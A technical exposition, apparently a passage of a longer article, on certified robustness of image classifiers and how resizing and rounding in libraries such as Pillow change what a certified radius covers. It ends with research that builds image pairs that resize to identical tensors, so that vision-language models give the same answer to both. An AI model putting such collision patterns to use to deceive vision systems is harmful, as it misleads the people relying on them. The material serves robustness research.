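If p₁ and p₂ both equal the p of ordinary smoothing, the radius is √2 times as large for the same noise. But each classifier gets only half the pixels, so its probability may be lower. Xia and colleagues therefore also tested noise weaker by a factor of about √2. At that level, equal probabilities give equal radii, so any gain must come from better classification. The table gives certified accuracy on ImageNet, using the better result from σ = 0.25 and 0.50 for ordinary smoothing and from σ = 0.18 and 0.36 for the dual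 method.

| How the system copes with noise | Ordinary, radius 0.5 | Dual, radius 0.5 | Ordinary, radius 1 | Dual, radius 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training on noisy pictures | 48.4% | 52.0% | 38.0% | 38.4% |
| Also rewarding consistent answers | 54.0% | 58.4% | 42.2% | 44.1% |
| Removing noise with a diffusion model | 46.2% | 53.4% | 31.2% | 38.0% |

The largest gains, in the last row, rest on the assumption that an adversarial change hardly affects the diffusion model's estimate of the noise. This is plausible, but the theorem does not cover it, because the proof requires each classifier to depend only on its own sub-image. Xia and colleagues recombine the two noisy sub-images before the diffusion model removes the noise.

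These were strong results in 2024, but the method that Sun, Mao and Vechev published in 2025 has since overtaken them at radius 1.

### Which tensor a published radius refers to

Everything that happens after the noise belongs to the base classifier and leaves the radius alone. Everything that happens before it needs a conversion.

| Work | Array that receives the noise | Steps between the noise and the network |
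|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues, ImageNet | 224 × 224, values from 0 to 1 | Standardisation of the colour channels |
| Kumar and colleagues, CIFAR-10 at reduced sizes | 8 × 8 or 16 × 16 | Enlargement to 32 × 32 |
| Xia and colleagues | Both halves of the picture | Enlargement of each half to full size |
| Zhang and Frank (2026), in *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression* | 64 × 64, values from 0 to 1 | Enlargement to 384 × 384, then standardisation |

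Cohen and colleagues write that they report radii "in the original coordinates", which refers to the brightness scale, not the original photograph. ImageNet networks usually expect standardised values, calculated by subtracting each colour channel's average and dividing by its standard deviation (here 0.229, 0.224 and 0.225). Cohen and colleagues make this step the first layer of the base classifier and add the noise before it, so their radii are on the 0-to-1 scale. If they had added the noise afterwards, a radius of 0.5 would have guaranteed only 0.5 × 0.224 = 0.11 on that scale.

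Their radii still refer to the 224 × 224 tensor, and the paper does not describe how the photographs were brought to that size. A common recipe is to resize first and then crop. The image-classification preset in a copy of PyTorch's torchvision library on DagsHub resizes to 256 by default, with bilinear interpolation, and takes the crop size as a separate setting. The crop copies some pixels and drops the rest, so it has norm 1 and only the resize affects the conversion. For a square raw image of 1280 pixels a side, β is then 1280/256 = 5, not 1280/224 ≈ 5.7.

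The certified tensor and the network's input differ most in the age-estimation experiment by Zhang and Frank. They used a pretrained network that estimates age from a 384 × 384 picture. They shrank 100 face photographs to 64 × 64, added noise at that size, and enlarged each noisy copy for the network. The output is a number of years, so the classification theorem doesn't apply. Instead, they bound how far the average prediction can move, using estimates of its mean, variance and gradient. With σ = 0.75, the prediction stays within 6 years for changes up to a mean ℓ2 radius of 2.15. The confidence level is 90% and relies on a large-sample approximation. The best competing method reached a mean radius of 0.82 and could not certify 59 of the 100 faces.

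On the 64 × 64 tensor, a radius of 2.15 is a root-mean-square change of about 5 grey levels. A reader who mistook it for a radius on the network's 384 × 384 input would calculate 0.8 grey levels, and would also misjudge which changes the certificate covers. Most changes to a 384 × 384 picture are not enlargements of any 64 × 64 change, and the certificate does not apply to them at any size.

The radius for the original photograph depends on how the program shrank it to 64 × 64, but the paper names a method only for the enlargement. If the photograph measured 640 × 640 pixels, the raw radius would be 21.5 (about 5 grey levels per value) with block averaging and 2.15 (about 0.5 grey levels per value) with nearest-neighbour resizing.

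## Rounding, and different raw images that resize to the same tensor

The conversion rules so far treat resizing as exact multiplication by A. Many resizers also round each result to a whole grey level to fit in 8 bits, so 100.48 becomes 100 and 100.52 becomes 101. Rounding makes little difference to ℓ∞ guarantees, but in ℓ2 it can cancel the entire gain from averaging.

According to its source code, Pillow resizes 8-bit images using kernel weights multiplied by 2²² and rounded to the nearest integer. For each resized value, it multiplies the pixels by these integers, adds the products, and scales the sum back to grey levels. It then rounds the result by adding half a level and dropping the fraction. Pillow rounds this way after the horizontal pass and again after the vertical pass.

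### Whole-level budgets in ℓ∞

q(v) denotes v rounded to the nearest whole number, with halves rounded up. q(v) never falls as v grows, and q(v + k) = q(v) + k for any whole number k. So if u ≤ v + k, then q(u) ≤ q(v + k) = q(v) + k, and the same holds with u and v swapped. Two values that differ by at most k levels before rounding therefore differ by at most k levels after it.

A non-negative kernel has an ℓ∞ norm of 1. If an attacker changes every raw pixel by at most 4 levels, each output of the first pass changes by at most 4, and rounding and the second pass keep the change within 4. An ℓ∞ certificate of 4 grey levels on the resized tensor therefore covers 4 levels on the raw image. The restriction to whole k doesn't matter for an 8-bit raw image, because its pixels can only change by whole levels. For the same reason, the guarantee of 0.33 grey levels per pixel that follows from an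 ℓ2 certificate of 0.5 covers no change to an 8-bit image.

When the kernel has negative weights, the bound rounds up to the next whole number after each pass. Pillow's bicubic kernel at β = 4 can enlarge a change by a factor of 1.17 per axis. A raw change of 5 levels becomes at most 5.9 after the first pass, which rounds up to 6, and then at most 7.03 after the second, which rounds up to 8. A certificate of 8 levels therefore covers 5 raw levels, the same whole number as without rounding.

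The rule can fail if the software rounds halves differently. PyTorch's *torch.round* rounds them to the nearest even number, so 100.5 becomes 100 and 101.5 becomes 102. Some versions of torchvision round resized 8-bit images this way. If a block averages exactly 100.5 and the attacker brightens all of it by one level, the resized value rises by two. This happens only when k is odd and both values are exact halves before rounding.

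Pillow is meant to round halves up but doesn't always do so. In the Pillow bug report *Slightly different Box down-sampling result*, an average of 127.5 becomes 128, but ten pixels that average 25.5 become 25. Pillow stores one tenth of 2²², which is 419,430.4, as 419,430, so the ten weights add up to slightly less than 1 and the result falls just short of 25.5. A maintainer attributed the discrepancy to limited internal precision and saw no effect on visual quality. The ℓ∞ guarantee for block averaging still holds, because the error shifts every half in the same direction. For other kernels up to 30 pixels wide, the error matters only when a value lies within 0.001 grey levels of a half.

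Libraries also differ in how they round. *Real World Robustness from Systematic Noise* (2021) shows a test pattern that nearest-neighbour resizing turns completely black in Pillow and completely white in OpenCV. The differences on photographs are slight, but the paper reports they are enough to cause wrong predictions. Anyone converting a certificate should therefore use the matrix and rounding rule of the library the system runs.

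### How rounding cancels the ℓ2 gain

Suppose β = 5 and the 25 pixels of one block add up to 2,512. Their average is 100.48, which the resizer rounds to 100. If the attacker raises one pixel by one level, the average becomes 100.52 and the resizer returns 101. The raw and resized changes both have length 1. Without rounding, the resized value would have changed by only 0.04.

For 8-bit images, rounding therefore raises the worst-case factor of block averaging from 1/β to 1, the same as for nearest-neighbour resizing. The factor goes no higher if the resizer rounds once. Moving a resized value by one level requires changing at least one raw pixel by at least one level. Moving it by t levels, where t is 2 or more, requires moving the block's average by more than t − 1. That takes a raw change longer than β(t − 1), which is at least t whenever β is 2 or more.

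The loss is largest for small changes. The next table gives the smallest raw change, in grey levels, that moves one resized value at β = 5 for a block just under a threshold.

| Movement of the resized value | Raw ℓ2 change, no rounding | Raw ℓ2 change, with rounding |
|---|---|---|
| 1 level | 5 | 1.0 |
| 2 levels | 10 | 5.3 |
| 5 levels | 25 | 20.2 |
| 10 levels | 50 | 45.2 |

Rounding barely helps a scaling attack, which moves typical values by about 95 grey levels, but it can help a much smaller perturbation near the edge of a certificate. On the 0–255 scale, a certified radius of 0.5 is 127.5 grey levels, and an attacker can leave it by changing 16,257 of the 150,528 resized values by one level each. If all of these values lie just beside a rounding threshold, the attacker only needs to change 16,257 raw pixels by one level each, which is again an ℓ2 change of 0.5. Exact averaging, without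 rounding, would have given a raw radius of 2.5.

Overlapping kernels can do worse than nearest-neighbour resizing, because one raw pixel contributes to several resized ones. Pillow's bilinear weights shrink the row 102, 100, 100, 100, 100, 100, 101, 101 to 100.36 and 100.43, which both round to 100. Raising the fourth pixel to 101 makes both values 100.54, which rounds to 101. In an 8 × 8 image that follows this pattern along both axes, changing one raw pixel by one level changes all four resized pixels by one level, a change of length 2. The exact operator norm for this resize is 0.26. With such rounding, a certificate of radius ε may therefore cover raw changes only up to ε/2.

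Truncating the average without first adding half a level would be even worse. Bagnall (2005), in *another out by 0.5 patch*, reported this behaviour in Pillow's predecessor, PIL. If a region is pure white except for one pixel of 254, the average is just under 255 and the output is 254. Truncation puts the thresholds at whole levels, where the averages of uniform areas lie, so a single darker pixel can darken the output anywhere in a clear sky or a white wall. Rounding to the nearest level puts the thresholds half a level from those averages, which is as far away as possible.

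### The margin for a particular image

The owner of a system can calculate the loss for any given image. For block averaging, the steps are as follows.

1. Resize the image without the final rounding.
2. For each resized value, count how many one-level steps in the raw block would carry it across the nearest threshold. If s steps are enough and s is at most 25, the cheapest way at β = 5 is to change s different pixels by one level each, with squared length s.
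3. Sort the values by s and add up the smallest ones until there are enough to leave the certified radius, which for a radius of 0.5 means 16,257 values.
4. Take the square root and divide by 255.

In a photograph with plenty of texture, the 25 possible remainders of a block's sum should occur about equally often. About 8% of values are then one step from a threshold, and another 8% are two steps away. For such a photograph, the procedure gives a raw radius of about 0.56, compared with 2.5 for exact averaging and 0.5 for the worst possible image. A uniform image, where every value is 13 steps from a threshold, would have a raw radius of 1.80.

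An attacker can't freely choose the direction of these moves, since a value just below a threshold is easy to raise but not to lower. If the attack requires a particular sign for each value, leaving the certified radius takes a raw change of about 0.69 in the textured photograph. But Pillow rounds twice, so a small raw change can move more of the values. With evenly spread remainders, a change of one raw level can move about 27% of the resized values, more than the 11% needed. The raw radius of an ordinary photograph is then 0.5, which removes the gain from averaging.

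Floating-point output avoids the loss. Pillow does not round the results if the program converts the image to floating point before resizing. *A Unified Theory of Image Scaling* (2026) compares resizing libraries using 32-bit floating-point values, without rounding or clipping. Arithmetic errors remain, but they are tiny compared with a grey level, so the raw radius is effectively 2.5 again. Adding the smoothing noise to the raw image also avoids the loss, because any later rounding is then part of the base classifier.

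### Raw changes that disappear completely

Rounding makes some small raw changes alter the resized tensor more than they otherwise would. Changes in the null space of A don't affect the resized tensor, so every certificate covers them, however large, as long as the pixel values stay in range.

With 8-bit images, some different raw images must resize to the same tensor because there are more possible raw images than tensors. Shrinking a greyscale image from 336 × 336 to 224 × 224 maps 256¹¹²⁸⁹⁶ possible raw images to at most 256⁵⁰¹⁷⁶ tensors, an average of at least 256⁶²⁷²⁰ raw images per tensor. Many images that share a tensor may look alike to a person, but in *Certified Interface Aliases*, Cakiroglu and colleagues construct pairs that look different and call for opposite answers to the same question, although the model receives the same numbers for both.

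The construction relies on the stored integer weights. Before rounding, a resizer like Pillow's is multiplication by an integer matrix K, so a computer can check without any error whether K sends a pattern of whole grey levels to zero. At β = 2, Pillow's antialiased bicubic kernel gives these two neighbouring rows, with every entry divided by 256:

```
-3  -9  29  111  111   29   -9  -3   0   0
 0   0  -3   -9   29  111  111  29  -9  -3
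```

Adding the pattern (1, −3, 3, −1) to the first four raw pixels changes the first resized value by −3 + 27 + 87 − 111 = 0 and the second by −9 + 9 = 0, both before the division by 256. The pattern also vanishes if it starts at any other odd-numbered pixel in this row. The attacker can make it visible by multiplying it by 20, which changes successive pixels by 20, −60, 60 and −20, and repeating it across the image. Because the horizontal pass removes the pattern completely, rounding has no difference to enlarge, and the vertical pass receives the same values as before.

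Cakiroglu and colleagues prove that every downscaler with integer weights has such patterns if the image is wide enough. At a scale factor of p/q, every p raw columns produce q resized ones. Requiring each resized value to stay the same gives q equations in p unknowns, which leaves at least p − q degrees of freedom. Because the equations have integer coefficients, they have solutions in fractions, and multiplying a solution by a common denominator gives whole numbers.

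However, these whole numbers may be too large to be differences between 8-bit pixels, which can differ by at most 255. For bicubic resizing at β = 1.5, every such pattern away from the borders contains an entry of at least 28 billion.

### Which patterns fit in 8 bits

Cakiroglu and colleagues decide whether a usable pattern exists by looking at all the integer patterns that vanish within a window of W columns. These patterns form a lattice, which means that the sum or difference of any two is also in the set. A small set of patterns, called a basis, generates the whole lattice. The program subtracts from each basis pattern the part that lies along the earlier ones. No non-zero pattern in the lattice is shorter than the shortest remainder.

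A pattern of W entries with none larger than 255 is at most 255√W long. If the lower bound exceeds this, no pattern in the window fits. Otherwise the program searches for a short pattern, and the case stays unresolved if it finds none.

The test was conclusive for all 20 bicubic resizing configurations. The researchers took these from the preprocessing of released vision-language models, some at non-default image sizes. A usable pattern existed for 17 configurations, all with whole-number scale factors: eleven at β = 2, three at β = 3, two at β = 4 and one at β = 6. The test ruled out a usable pattern for the other three, two at β = 1.5 and one at β = 2.5.

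A separate test covered four kernels at seven scale factors. Each number in the table is the largest entry of a pattern that the program found.

| Kernel | β = 1.5 | 2 | 3 | 3.01 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box | not tested | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Bilinear | ruled out | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Bicubic | ruled out | 3 | 13 | ruled out | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| Lanczos | ruled out | ruled out | ruled out | ruled out | unresolved | 35 | 16 |

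The result for the box filter at β = 1.5 is inconclusive because the program could not reproduce the filter exactly. Larger scale factors generally allow smaller entries because more raw pixels per resized value can cancel one another. Lanczos weights come from sines and have no simple ratios, which probably explains why a usable pattern appears only at high β.

At β = 2.5, and for Lanczos at 3 and 3.01, "ruled out" applies only to patterns that repeat the same column offsets on selected rows. Even where it applies to patterns of every shape, it covers only changes that vanish before rounding and therefore work on any raw image with enough room in its pixel range. Two particular raw images can still produce slightly different values that round to the same tensor.

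### Why rounding a real-valued pattern fails

A simpler method uses ordinary linear algebra to calculate a null vector v of A with fractional entries, then rounds each entry to a whole grey level and adds the result to the image. Cakiroglu and colleagues tried this as a control 72 times, at scale factors from 1.41 to 8, and it never produced an exact match.

Rounding v adds an error e of up to half a level in each pixel. The resizer removes v but usually not e, so the values before the final rounding move by Ae. Most still round to the same level, but some close to a rounding threshold cross it and change by one level. About 1% of the 602,112 resized values differed between the two images. If the values are spread evenly between thresholds, this corresponds to an average movement of about 0.01 grey levels before rounding. The resized images would match exactly only if no value crossed a threshold.

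A robustness certificate doesn't need an exact match. If each of the 6,000 values differs by one level, the resized tensors are about 0.30 apart in ℓ2 norm. A network with a certified radius of 0.5 at either tensor would give both images the same label. The researchers needed an exact match because they wanted a proof that applies to every model, including models with no certificate.

### Opposite answers and one tensor

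In the main construction, one image contains two horizontal bands and the other contains three. A vision-language model takes a question about the image and a proposed reasoning step as input, then classifies the step as correct or incorrect. A step that assumes two bands is correct for the first image and wrong for the second.

The raw images are far apart even though the distance between their resized tensors is zero. At the strength used in the experiments, an extra band one pixel high in an image 896 pixels wide is an ℓ2 change of about 9 on the 0-to-1 scale, if it affects all three colour channels.

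| System | Resize | Pairs with identical tensors |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | β = 2 | 15 of 15 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | β = 2 | 10 of 10 |
| VisualPRM-8B | Nine tiles at β = 2 and a thumbnail at β = 6 | 20 of 20 |
| Preprocessors of four other models | β = 2 | 24 of 24 |

VisualPRM receives two resized versions of the image, so the pattern has to vanish under both resizes. This raises the pattern's largest entry from 3 to 7, and the pixels change by up to 140 levels. None of the 147 controls produced identical tensors. The controls were the 72 rounded patterns, 45 patterns from outside the null space, and 30 attempts in which the system didn't shrink the image. Cakiroglu and colleagues could measure the models' scores for accepting or rejecting the step on 18 pairs. The scores were identical within all 18 pairs and differed in all 18 matched controls.

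The box filter has the simplest pattern, (1, −1), which leaves the resized image unchanged at every scale factor tested from 2 up. The small norm that protects averaging against scaling attacks does not prevent this, because the raw change is visible but the resized change is zero.

A pair resizes to the same tensor only under resizers for which its pattern vanishes. The bicubic pattern above also vanishes under antialiased bilinear resizing at β = 2, in both 8-bit and floating-point arithmetic, because the weights at that scale are simple fractions that a computer stores exactly. It does not vanish under box or Lanczos resizing. Compressing the raw images as JPEGs can also make their resized tensors differ.

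Such pairs are unlikely to occur by accident. None of the 200 benchmark images the researchers examined had an original size that gave a whole-number scale factor. After they resized the images to 896 × 896 pixels, 48 could carry the pattern at full strength without exceeding the pixel range, and the marks were clearly legible in only 8. But someone who wants a collision can choose both the size and content of the image.

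### What "certified" means for these pairs

Cakiroglu and colleagues call their constructions certified pairs, which they distinguish from certified robustness. A robustness certificate proves that one network's label stays the same under every change up to a stated size, while a certified pair proves that the network's entire input stays the same under a single change, which may be very large. To prove this, the researchers compute a cryptographic fingerprint of everything the preprocessing passes on for each image and check that the fingerprints match. They don't need the network's weights, and the result holds for any network that receives nothing else from the raw image.

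If a network had a robustness certificate at the shared tensor, the certificate would apply to both raw images. It would prove that the network gives both the same label, and that this label doesn't change under small changes. Since the correct answers are opposite, one of the two certified answers must be wrong. A larger certified radius or a better network can't fix this, because the two images are identical after resizing. A model that answers at random may sometimes be right about both images, but its average accuracy over the pair is exactly one half. If such pairs make up 10% of the pairs in a test set, no model that receives only the resized tensors can score above 95% on average.

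Asking the model to look again or reason for longer doesn't help either, since it works from the same tensor. A remedy has to change the model's input, for example by resizing a crop of the raw image at higher resolution. The crop must also preserve the evidence, and the model must use that evidence. When the researchers gave Qwen2.5-VL a crop from the centre of the image, its accuracy improved on 13 of 80 pairs, stayed the same on 60 and fell on 7.
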